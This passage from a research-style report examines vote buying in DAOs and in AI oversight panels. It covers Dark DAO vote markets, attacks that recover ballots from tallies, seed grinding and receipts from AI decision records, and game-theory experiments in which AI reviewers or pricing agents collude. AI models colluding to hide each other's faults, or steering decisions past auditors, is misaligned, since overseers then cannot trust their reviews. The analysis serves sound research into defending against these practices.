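Vote markets also weakened an existing rule that barred Arbitrum's candidates from giving themselves more than a third of their own votes. Goverland lists a proposal to drop the rule because vote-buying services made it impossible to enforce. In the July 2026 election to the same committee, which again used encrypted ballots, one candidate reported giving themselves half of their votes, according to *Oversight and Transparency Committee (OAT)*.

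### A vote market that nobody can see

LobbyFi publishes its sales, and its customers have to trust it. Austgen and colleagues built a prototype of a vote market that would work without public sales or a trusted broker. They call it a Dark DAO, a name from a 2018 blog post, and it is designed to buy votes in another DAO without revealing who sold them.

The prototype runs on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain whose programs run inside secure hardware, so that even the people operating the computers cannot read a program's secrets. A sale works like this:

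1. The seller asks the program for a new wallet. The program creates the private key inside the hardware and never releases it, and the seller moves their tokens to the wallet.
2. The seller uses the wallet normally by asking the program to sign transactions.
3. To sell a vote on one proposal, the seller gives the program the sole right to sign ballots on it. The program then refuses to sign any other ballot the seller requests on that proposal.
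4. The program pays the seller from money the buyer has deposited, and signs the ballot the buyer wants.

Austgen and colleagues call the key "encumbered" because its owner can use it only within limits that the program enforces. The buyer gets only the vote, so the seller doesn't risk losing the tokens. The seller also can't take the money and then vote differently. A simple receipt would not give the buyer this assurance on Snapshot, because voters there can change their votes until voting ends.

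A seller might try to cheat by signing a ballot before giving up the right to sign. This is impractical on Snapshot because a valid ballot includes a code computed from the proposal's exact text and creation time. The seller would have to predict both before the proposal existed.

At October 2023 prices, a seller paid about a third of a cent in fees to set up a wallet and sell one vote. The organiser paid about two cents to put the market's programs on the blockchain. These figures exclude the bribes, but such low costs would not make large-scale vote-buying expensive.

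Onlookers cannot distinguish an encumbered wallet from any other. An investigator could pose as a buyer and learn the addresses behind the votes it bought, but it would have to pay for them, which would encourage more people to sell. Sellers could also move their tokens to new addresses. The investigator could see how much money buyers had offered, and buyers could not have spent more than that. The secrecy depends on the hardware, and Austgen and colleagues did not consider attacks that break it or that infer its secrets from patterns of use. Sapphire also reveals the sender and recipient of every transaction, so an observer might learn something from when transactions occur.

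The market could do damage without buying many votes. If its organisers proved that, say, 10% of token holders had joined, members of the target DAO might doubt every close result, with no way to identify the sellers or show that the rest of the vote was honest.

Encumbered keys can also defeat rules meant to limit large holders. Under quadratic voting, a member's weight is the square root of their tokens, so someone with 256 tokens has a weight of 16. Suppose that person keeps 4 tokens and lends 4 to each of 63 sellers. The program makes the sellers' accounts vote as directed and return the tokens. Each of the 64 accounts has a weight of 2, for a total of 128, which is eight times the original weight. Checking that every account belongs to a different person would not help, because they do.

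The prototype is awkward to use, so Austgen and colleagues also designed a simpler version for people who do not care about voting. A holder exchanges ordinary tokens for new ones that keep the financial value but not the vote. The program auctions the votes and shares the income among the holders of the new tokens, much as LobbyFi earns income for people who delegate to it. This version is less private because anyone who exchanges the new tokens back learns an address that the market controls, and the winner of an auction can read the addresses from the signed ballots.

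Austgen and colleagues did not think Dark DAOs were a current threat, because a few people hold most of the votes in existing DAOs and a buyer can approach them directly. A secret market becomes useful when a buyer needs votes from thousands of small holders, so the danger should grow as DAOs spread their votes more widely. The Arbitrum sale fits this view, since one wallet supplied nearly all the votes.

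### Proving that a key is free

A DAO could block votes from encumbered keys by requiring what Austgen and colleagues call a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that somebody has seen the whole private key, or could have. An encumbered wallet cannot safely provide this proof, since anyone who had the key could sign a different ballot and break the deal. An ordinary proof that someone knows the key would not be enough, because the secure hardware holds the key and could produce that proof for the seller.

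This would close a gap that Finogina and colleagues found in several verifiable voting schemes, which fail when hardware keeps a voter's key from the voter. Austgen and colleagues expected that phones, which have their own secure hardware, might soon produce such proofs cheaply, provided Ethereum made the signatures phones use cheaper to check.

The proof shows that the owner is free to use the key, but the owner may still have accepted a bribe. The wallet that supplied LobbyFi's votes could presumably have passed the test, because its owner had chosen to delegate them. Where ballots are public, a buyer can also pay people after seeing how they voted. The proof is useful mainly alongside secret ballots, where it preserves the seller's ability to cheat the buyer.

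### What the totals give away

Even if a DAO keeps its ballots permanently secret and voters keep control of their keys, the tally can reveal how they voted, because their votes have different weights.

In an example from Breckenridge and colleagues, Alice has a voting weight of 1.2 and everyone else has a weight of 1. The DAO announces 1,507 for yes and 2,510.2 for no. Only Alice's weight could have produced the 0.2, so anyone can tell that she voted no, even though nobody opened her ballot. A buyer who had promised to pay her for a yes would know not to pay, and she could not plausibly lie about her vote.

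In the Arbitrum election, LobbyFi had said it would give its 19.3 million votes to a single candidate. Eight of the twelve candidates received fewer votes than that, so none of them could have received all of LobbyFi's votes. Anyone who had bought the votes for one of those eight would have known from the totals alone that LobbyFi had cheated them.

Breckenridge and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into an attack. If a holder has more votes than an option received, the holder must have chosen something else. When only one option remains possible, the attacker subtracts that holder's votes from the totals and looks for the next large holder whose choice the remaining totals reveal.

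For groups of up to 45 voters, a second method searches for combinations of weights that add up to the published totals. If the weights are 1, 1.1 and 1.3 and the result is 2.3 to 1.1, the holders of 1 and 1.3 must have voted for the winner. Token balances often have 18 decimal places, so two different combinations almost never give the same total unless some voters hold exactly equal amounts. To avoid trying all of the roughly 35 trillion combinations of 45 yes-or-no votes, the attack divides the voters into two halves, lists the few million possible sums for each, and looks for one sum from each half that together equal the published total.

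The researchers tested the attack on 3,844 proposals that 31 DAOs voted on through Snapshot between September 2020 and February 2025. Because the real ballots were public, they could run the attack without using the ballots and then check its results against them. They assumed that an attacker would know who had voted and with what weight, which is normal in token voting. The attack identified at least one person's vote with certainty on 3,118 proposals, or 81%, and every vote on 1,122. On the 3,118 vulnerable proposals, it revealed an average of 42% of the ballots, which carried 85% of the voting weight.

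Small groups had almost no privacy. The attack recovered every ballot in 791 of the 878 proposals with 45 or fewer voters. It failed to do so in the rest only because people with identical weights had voted differently. Larger groups had more privacy unless a few members held most of the votes. Arbitrum had about ten times as many voters per proposal as Aavegotchi, a DAO for an online game, but its votes were more concentrated. When the winning margin was above 90%, the method for large holders revealed 88% of the voting weight in Arbitrum and 38% in Aavegotchi.

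Giving every vote equal weight removes most of this leak. If a panel of AI models decides by two votes to one, the totals do not show who dissented. But if the panel gives more weight to models with better records, its totals could expose individual votes, as in Alice's case.

### Measuring privacy by the price of a bribe

Breckenridge and colleagues describe a bribery game to measure how much a buyer gains from such leaks. Each voter would lose an amount U if yes won. Only the voter knows U, but everyone knows how likely each possible amount is. The buyer wants yes to win and promises each voter a sum b on some condition. That condition can depend only on what the organisers publish, because voters in the game have no other way to prove how they voted. Everyone then votes at the same time, the organisers publish the result, and the buyer pays the voters whose conditions are met.

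Let Δ be the chance that a voter's ballot is pivotal, and let α be the increase in the voter's chance of being paid if they vote yes instead of no. Voting yes is worthwhile if

αb ≥ ΔU.

This is the same condition as for the smallest bribe that works. The gap q₁ − q₀ is now α, and the cost c is the harm from a yes result multiplied by the chance of causing it. Breckenridge and colleagues also show that α directly measures a loss of privacy. They define plausible deniability by comparing how likely each vote seems before and after the result, and prove that a voter's average deniability is 1 − α.

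B-privacy is the smallest total of these promises that wins the vote with probability p:

B(p) = min Σ bᵢ, subject to Pr(yes wins) ≥ p.

A buyer of yes votes does best by paying each voter whenever the published result is at least as likely if that voter voted yes as if they voted no. How well this works depends on whether the organisers publish every ballot, the exact totals, totals with random error added, or only the winner.

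Suppose a voter holds 1% of the votes, would lose 10 if yes won, and has a 5% chance of being pivotal. If that chance stays the same throughout, the formulas give these prices:

| What the organisers publish | α | Smallest bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Every ballot | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exact totals | up to 1 | as little as 0.5 |
| Totals with random error, and the winner | at most 0.18 | at least 2.7 |
| Only the winner | 0.05 | 10 |

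When every ballot is public, the buyer has to compensate the voter only for the small chance that their vote causes the harm. The buyer has to cover the voter's full loss from that harm if only the winner is public, as with secret votes in Dal Bó's model. Publishing exact totals may be no better than publishing ballots, because the totals can reveal how the voter voted.

In the game, the buyer can offer each voter only one sum, which excludes Dal Bó's extra payments for decisive votes. The game also counts the money promised, which can be more than the buyer ends up paying. It covers only votes between two options in which everyone takes part, so it could not represent the Arbitrum election, where voters could divide their votes among twelve candidates.

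### Adding error to the totals

Publishing totals with a random error hides individual votes while still showing roughly how close the result was. Breckenridge and colleagues add an error that is usually small. In their main test, 95% of errors are no more than 10% of all votes. If the result is 50.1% to 49.9%, even a small error could make the loser appear to have won, so the organisers also publish the true winner.

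Naming the winner weakens the protection. A pivotal vote changes the winner, and the buyer can see that whatever the error. If the vote is not pivotal, the buyer has only the inexact totals to go on. The bound on α is therefore

α ≤ Δ + (1 − Δ)D,

where D measures how much the voter's weight changes the range of totals the buyer might see. For this size of error, D is about 0.14 for someone with 1% of the votes and 0.95 for someone with 20%. The error hides the small holder well and the large holder hardly at all.

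To estimate the effect on prices, Breckenridge and colleagues simulated bribery on 3,582 proposals in 30 DAOs. They could not observe how strongly voters cared about each result, so they drew the strength of each preference at random, with about 84% of voters preferring the option they had actually chosen. The simulated buyer sought a 90% chance of reversing the historical result. On average, this cost 1.5 times as much with the random error as with every ballot public, and 2.9 times as much when only the winner was published.

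The gain was larger on the 649 proposals where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the result. On those proposals, random error multiplied the price by 4.1, and publishing only the winner multiplied it by 14.2. The paper's introduction describes the 4.1-fold gain as an improvement over exact totals, but the experiment measured it against publishing every ballot. The figures for random error are conservative because they use the upper bound on α.

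Those 649 proposals were only 18% of the sample. On the rest, four or fewer voters could have changed the result, usually because they held so many tokens. In the Balancer DAO, one holder had more than half the votes on almost every yes-or-no proposal. That holder's side always won those proposals, so announcing the winner revealed the holder's vote no matter how much error the totals contained. Elsewhere, more error did not help much, since most of the benefit came from the first 10%.

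A panel with equal votes can have the same problem because it is small. Even a unanimous panel needs at least nine members before five would have to switch their votes to change the result. The simulations used token holders, so the 4.1-fold gain is not an estimate for AI panels, but there is little reason to expect as large a gain from adding error to the totals of a panel of three or five.

Random error also makes the count harder to check. The public can no longer compare the totals with the ballots, so the organisers would have to prove that they counted correctly and chose the error honestly. Whoever calculates the exact totals could still sell them to a buyer.

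Breckenridge and colleagues advise DAOs to focus on protecting and monitoring their largest holders. In one ApeCoin proposal with 452 voters, the simulated buyer bribed only 29 people even when every ballot was public, and fewer when the organisers published less. Patrick McCorry of the Arbitrum Foundation, who co-wrote the paper, had come first in the election in which hitmonlee.eth bought votes.

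## Which records of an AI decision could serve as a receipt

Anyone with a copy of an AI model can run it again on the same case. If the second run has to give the same answer as the first, a buyer with a copy can work out how the model decided without a receipt. Vote totals can also reveal how a token holder voted, but a buyer can't check by rerunning the holder's decision.

### Running the decision again

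A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe how most current software chooses each token:

1. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, turn the text so far into a score for every possible next token.
2. The software draws a random number for each token. The numbers come from a generator that always produces the same series when it starts from the same seed.
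3. The software multiplies each random number by the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the text is, and adds the result to the token's score.
4. The token with the highest total comes next, and the process repeats with the longer text.

Suppose an AI model on an oversight panel is choosing between "approve", with a score of 2.0, and "reject", with a score of 1.7. The temperature is 1, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.1 and 0.6. Adding these to the scores gives 2.1 and 2.3, so the model writes "reject". Anyone who knows the weights, the input, the settings and the seed can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. At a temperature of zero, the model doesn't use the random numbers, so they don't need the seed.

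Some services already rely on checks of a model's output. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which independent parties rerun a model and compare the outputs bit by bit. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes blockchain systems that accept a model's answer unless somebody disputes it within a time limit, which works if at least one honest party is checking.

Until recently, though, the same question often produced different answers even at a temperature of zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab asked one model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. This happened because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many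 users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, so the answer depended slightly on how busy the server was. When the researchers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix made the model slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind another program for running models later cut the overhead to about 34%.

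Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that operators may not need to slow their systems down to make results reproducible. Ordinary software gave bit-identical results whenever the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work among chips and batch size were the same, except in a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced every bit of several Nvidia chips' results on an ordinary processor, mostly for single blocks of a small model, so a checker may not need the same hardware. Other researchers have built software that removes the variation at its source. One such system, *Vosti* (2026), passed all 5,488 bitwise comparisons across seven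 models.

A buyer rarely needs this precision. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A buyer who only wants to know whether a model approved a proposal would often get the right answer from any run. Close cases are less predictable, especially when the model reasons at length first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that tiny rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the accuracy of the answers.

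Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by feeding the recorded text to a trusted copy of the model instead of generating it again. At each position, they check which token the copy would have produced with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three candidates. This check is also faster than generating the text.

### Where the secret has to be

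A voter who leaves the booth without a receipt has kept the vote secret, because nobody can reproduce the voter's memory and mood. A buyer could learn a model's decision by rerunning the model, so the decision stays secret only if the buyer lacks something needed for the rerun, such as the input, the seed, the weights or the model's identity.

A confidential input protects the decision only if its contents could change the answer. If every plausible version of a secret file leads to approval, the buyer does not need to see the file.

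A secret seed has the same limit. Suppose a buyer runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the panel's case with 100 different seeds and gets 95 approvals. The buyer can be about 95% sure of the vote without knowing the real seed. A secret seed hides a decision well only when the decision is close. Whoever knows the seed can also give it to the buyer, just as a voter can give away the random number used to encrypt a ballot.

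An operator who chooses the seed can also use it to choose the outcome. If the model approves a proposal one time in ten, the operator needs about ten attempts to find a seed that produces an approval, and can then report that run as the official one and pass every check. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by deriving the seed from a number that the customer supplies.

If a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders cannot repeat the run, and Karvonen and colleagues note that their methods cannot check such a company. But if the company sells access to the same model, a buyer can submit the same case and get a good prediction of the panel's decision. The prediction is not proof, because the panel may have used another version of the model or different instructions.

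A panel could also draw each member at random from several models and not announce which it drew. This hides a vote only when the models would disagree, and any text the panel publishes may reveal which model wrote it. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a test that compares samples from a service with samples from known weights. The test detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%, using an average of ten samples per prompt. One short verdict would provide little evidence for such a test, but a long reasoning trace would provide more.

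A buyer who reruns a model and gets "approve" also needs evidence that the panel used the same input and seed for its official decision. A panel that wants the public to be able to check its work would announce both, which would give the buyer that evidence.

A receipt is less dangerous when the bribe goes to the AI's operator than when it goes to a voter, who is free to choose either way. If the operator has promised to run a named model on a published input with a seed chosen by someone else, anyone who reruns the model will notice a changed vote. The operator could still sell whatever the public cannot check, such as the wording of private instructions. The protection also fails if the input contains the offer and the model itself responds to it, because everyone who reruns the model will then confirm the bought decision as correct.

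### Signed logs and secure hardware

The simplest record is a log of the system's actions with a digital signature on each entry. Signing takes very little computation, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the matching private key signed the entry. The signature does not show that the entry is true. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, rejects signed receipts because they come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

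A signed log entry does not, on its own, prove to a buyer which decision the panel counted, because a bribed operator could sign an entry that reads "approve" for the buyer while sending "reject" to the panel. The log becomes a good receipt if the panel publishes the entry it counted, or if the action is visible anyway, as a payment or a vote on a blockchain would be.

In attestation, a secure chip, rather than the operator, signs a statement that a particular program ran on it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that the chip can certify that an output came from running a given program on a given input, while hiding any of the three. The designers of a panel can therefore choose what the certificate reveals. It could show that every member ran the approved model and disclose only the tally, or it could certify each vote to anyone who asks, which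 would give buyers a receipt. Dark DAOs use the same kind of hardware to assure buyers that the votes they pay for are delivered.

Anyone who relies on the certificate has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Xia and colleagues point out that attackers have broken the protection of one Intel design by observing side effects as it ran. They rate secure hardware as the fastest and most widely used of the main methods. One design they cite cut the overhead for an image-recognition model from 26 times to 1.09 times, although that model is far smaller than the language models a panel would use. Song adds that attestation ties a service to particular chips and does not cover some that large providers use, such as Google's TPUs.

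### Proofs that a model gave the answer

A company that keeps its model's weights private can publish a commitment to them and later use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model gave a certain answer, without revealing the weights. Solberg notes that anyone can check a cryptographic proof later without having the weights, which is what a buyer would want from a receipt. Song expects customers to forward proofs to others and requires that the proofs be safe for anyone to hold.

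Such a proof keeps the company's weights, private instructions and any hidden reasoning secret, but the answer is part of the public statement. To hide a vote as well, the panel would have to prove a statement about an encrypted vote, or use a designated-verifier proof that convinces only an auditor.

These proofs have recently become affordable for important decisions. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets customers check that a response came from the model they were promised. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model. Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. It costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters, which is too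 little to deter anyone considering a bribe of any size.

Solberg's system covers every token of a reply, but it is not zero-knowledge, and a company that used it on private weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs. Its proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whose preferred token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions, so a panel would have to adopt that version as its official one. According to Solberg, FlashProve hides the weights but by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after a window of 1,024 tokens. That check would cover little of a long report, but it could cover the whole vote of a panel member that ends its opinion with "approve" or "reject".

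Cheaper proofs often cover too little to settle a single vote. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 pieces and proved five of them: the first, the last, and three chosen at random from the other 161. This took 21 minutes. If exactly one of the 161 pieces is false, the chance of catching it is

3/161 ≈ 1.9%,

and it would take 37 independent audits of the same fault to have an even chance. The operator must also commit to the whole run before learning which pieces the auditor will check, or it can keep trying until the sample misses the false one.

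Song's default settings accept a reply even if just under half of its tokens break the rule for choosing them. Song defends this by arguing that a provider who swaps in a cheaper model will break the rule far more often than that. But changing a vote may require changing only one token, and Song says the system does not guard against small changes to the output. Such a tolerant proof would be a poor receipt for a vote buyer and equally poor evidence for an auditor.

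### Checking a sample

Spot checks test whether a service generally runs the model it promised. Karvonen and colleagues could tell within 300 tokens that a provider had compressed a model's weights to four bits, but subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. The result of a check on a batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens applies to the batch as a whole, not to each reply in it. The checker pays only to run the model over a sample, and text from these models costs a few dollars per million tokens.

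A report that the batch passed gives a buyer almost no information about any one vote. But auditors sometimes publish the cases they sampled, and rare but reliable evidence can be almost as useful to a buyer as a full record. An audit office that released every fifth decision in full might therefore offer little protection against bribery.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an arrangement that would leave less data that could leak. The provider records the scores behind each choice of token, proves results only for requests that an audit selects at random, and can delete the other records after a set period. A buyer who wanted one of those other records would have to get it before the provider deleted it.

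### What a reasoning trace proves

A published reasoning trace proves very little on its own, since the operator could have written it. One remedy is a fingerprint of the model's internal values. TOPLOC, for example, records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer as it processes the text, and a checker with the weights recomputes them. This shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it, and obtain a perfect fingerprint.

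Checking each token against the seed gives stronger evidence, because it shows that the model would have chosen those words. Song's system is meant to prove the same about reasoning the customer never sees, within the tolerance already described.

Even a trace that the model certainly wrote may not explain the decision. The model computes its verdict from both the input and the trace, so an offer in the input can influence the verdict directly while the trace lists only respectable reasons. A trace that mentions the offer shows that the model noticed it and perhaps weighed it, but not how much it mattered. A model that writes "I will ignore this" may still be influenced. Checking that the reasoning suits the answer would not help, because reasons can be relevant to a verdict without having produced it. *From Models to Services* describes a system, CoIn, that uses this kind of check to catch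 companies billing for made-up reasoning, with a detection rate of up to 94.7%.

Rerunning the model is a better test of cause. An auditor can remove the offer from the input, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer changes. Suppose that over 100 seeds the model approves a proposal 80 times with the offer and 30 times without it. The offer then raised the approval rate by 50 percentage points, whatever the traces contain. No one can do this with a human judge. The auditor needs the weights and has to know which part of the input to remove, so the test would miss an offer made privately to an operator who then reworded the instructions.

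A trace gives an auditor only weak evidence of why a model voted as it did, but a buyer mainly needs to know how it voted, and the trace usually states the verdict or argues openly for it. A panel that keeps its votes secret but publishes its members' traces has therefore in effect published the votes. Deleting the last line of each trace would seldom hide them.

### Who can learn what

The table assumes that the panel does not otherwise publish its members' votes. A buyer starts with the same access as the public, but may be able to pay an operator or auditor for more.

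| Record | Operator | Appointed auditor | Public, including buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed action log | Writes the entries and could sign false ones | Can compare entries with the votes the panel counted | Only the operator's word, unless the counted entry or the action is public |
| Reasoning trace | Sees it all, and could replace it if nobody checks | With the weights and seed, can check who wrote it | Usually reveals the vote, but not what caused it |
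| Rerun of an open-weight model | Can disclose a secret input or seed | Can repeat the exact run, and repeat it without a suspected offer | The vote itself if input and seed are public, and a good guess in clear cases if only the seed is secret |
| Hardware attestation | Sees only what the program reveals, if the chip is secure | Can check which program ran | A receipt if the certificate shows each vote, but usually not if it covers only the tally |
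| Zero-knowledge proof | Sees the vote and can pass on the proof | Can check the answer without the weights | A receipt if the statement includes the vote |
| Statistical spot check | Already knows the sampled votes | Learns whether the service generally runs the promised model | Almost nothing about one vote, unless the auditor publishes the sample |

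## Experiments with AI agents that can observe one another

Another AI model might also try to buy a panel member's vote, offering a favour instead of money. Two models that review each other's work could agree to overlook each other's faults. This would be collusion in which each model is both buyer and seller, and each would have a reason to seek evidence that the other was keeping the agreement.

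Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, represent this kind of bargain as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose two models have each seen the other break a rule, and each can report it or keep quiet. With the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues use, the results are:

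| First model, second model | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Quiet, quiet | 2, 2 |
| Quiet, reports | −1, 3 |
| Reports, quiet | 3, −1 |
| Reports, reports | 0, 0 |

Keeping quiet always costs a model 1 and gives its partner 3. Let q₁ be the chance that the partner keeps quiet if the model does, and q₀ the chance that the partner keeps quiet if the model reports. Keeping quiet is worthwhile if

3(q₁ − q₀) ≥ 1.

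This is the condition for the smallest bribe that works, with the partner's silence as a payment of 3 and a cost of 1. If the partner chooses without knowing anything about the model, it is equally likely to stay silent whether the model stays silent or reports, so both models report. The bargain works only if the partner's choice depends on the model's choice closely enough for those two chances to differ by at least one third.

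### Programs that read each other's code

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how computer programs can open that gap even if they meet only once. Each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither player gains by switching.

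Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that AI agents able to read each other's source code could make commitments that humans cannot. People can promise to cooperate if the other side does, but the other side cannot read their intentions.

The method also works for other games and for more than two players. Each program contains an agreed plan and, for every player, a punishment that reduces that player's payoff as far as the others can force it down. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others punish that player. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they would get while being punished. Many outcomes meet that condition, and they need not be good for anyone outside the game. Panel members that could read each other's code could in principle use this method to enforce careful reviews, or to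 enforce an agreement to approve everything.

Comparing programs' texts is fragile, because one extra blank line makes two programs different. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that act the same get the same treatment. A program can also search for a proof of what its opponent will do. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it.

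Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each needs proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, each copy would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this much, so it can prove the statement itself. Both copies then find that proof and cooperate.

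### How much the programs have to know

Real AI agents rarely have complete access to each other, so Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs have only partial information. They used eight programs:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| DBot | Unless the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot |
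| OBot | If the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot, and would cooperate with CooperateBot or EBot |
| DupocBot | If it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | Unless it can prove that the opponent will defect against it |

Duclaux and colleagues first let every program read its opponent's code. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but there were also equilibria in which both players always cooperated, and one in which they both cooperated 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used DupocBot at least a ninth of the time. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended up fully cooperative, which in the oversight example means that every pair colluded.

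In the main experiment, each program received only a signal that made some of the eight programs more likely than others to be its opponent. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At 0 the signal reveals nothing, and at 1 it identifies the opponent. A second setting, caution, is how probable it must be, given the signal, that the opponent is one the program would cooperate with. If that probability is 70%, the program cooperates at a caution of 0.5 and defects at 0.8.

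Behavioural signals made it hard to tell apart programs that act alike, while code signals made it hard to tell apart programs with similar text. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation needed a transparency of only 0.14 with behavioural signals and 0.07 with code signals. At a caution of 1, full cooperation needed complete transparency.

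Cautious programs therefore needed high transparency to collude, while less cautious ones needed very little. The exact thresholds are less informative, because each program switches from defecting to cooperating at a fixed level of confidence, which partly explains why the shift to cooperation was sudden. Below the threshold, populations nearly always settled on defection, but in three narrow ranges of low transparency they cycled without settling. The results of two pairings also depend on an unsolved question in logic. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer for their main results. Under the other, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

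All eight programs are also far simpler than a language model. Duclaux and colleagues expect the same pattern in advanced models, but say much work remains before the theory can apply to them.

### Changing an action without the partner noticing

Duclaux and colleagues also proved a result that does not depend on the eight programs. A player has "undetectable deviations" if they can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action they want. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which nobody randomises have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

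To prove this, suppose the programs have reached an equilibrium in which one player would do better with a different action, given the other's action. That player can switch to a program that takes the better action but looks the same as before. The other program receives the same signal and so acts the same way. The first player therefore gains by switching, which means the original outcome was not an equilibrium.

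The theorem generally requires both players to have this freedom, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is enough for one player to have it. A player who can report without being noticed will always do so, and the other player then does better by reporting too. If the same holds for a pair of colluding reviewers, protecting one reviewer's ability to break the deal would protect against collusion by both.

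Duclaux and colleagues compare the theorem to Holmstrom's informativeness principle. It also closely parallels receipt-freeness, which they do not mention. A voter in a receipt-free election can cheat the buyer with a forged record, and a program that can deviate undetectably can report its partner while appearing loyal. In both cases, q₁ equals q₀ (or very nearly so, in an election), and the promised reward has no influence.

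The parallel is limited because the theorem requires the original program and its replacement to look exactly the same. It does not cover deviations that are merely hard to detect, and the experiments show that agents can collude even with incomplete information.

Another difference is that a vote buyer looks for evidence of how someone has voted, while these programs look for evidence of how their partner will act. A secret ballot hides only the first kind, so if two panel members run the same open-weight model, each might still predict the other's decision without seeing its vote. The theorem is also about a single meeting, whereas panel members might deal with each other many times.

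### Language models that write and read strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models had more trouble with strategies that involved chance.

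In a second experiment, AI agents wrote programs to play against each other, and could read the opponent's previous program before writing the next. The researchers told some agents to avoid deception and others to use it where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote programs that included feints, but did not score much better than their opponents. The test was modest, since all the agents ran on one model, Kimi K2.

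These models could read each other's strategies because the strategies were short programs. A model that decides without first writing a program leaves its partner no comparable text to inspect. Its weights are billions of numbers, and its reasoning trace may not explain its decision. The partner may therefore have much less information than the programs in these games had about each other, unless it can run a copy of the model.

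### Pricing agents that watch each other's prices

Sellers can collude without reading each other's code, because each can see whether the other has cut its price. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 a day if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge the competitive price. A seller who undercuts the other earns 14 for one day. Undercutting gains 4 at once, but if the rival notices and stops cooperating for good, it costs 4 on every later day. Let δ measure patience, as the value today of one unit of income tomorrow, and let ρ be the chance that the rival notices. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

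4 ≤ 4ρδ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ).

If the rival is certain to notice, δ must be at least 0.5. If the rival notices half the time, δ must be at least two thirds, and if the rival never notices, no amount of patience is enough. The record of past prices serves the same purpose here as a receipt.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested predictions like these with agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The agents set prices over and over in a simulated market. They saw their own sales and profits but not the formula that produced them, and their instructions made them patient or short-sighted. Two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. The other combinations raised prices by these amounts:

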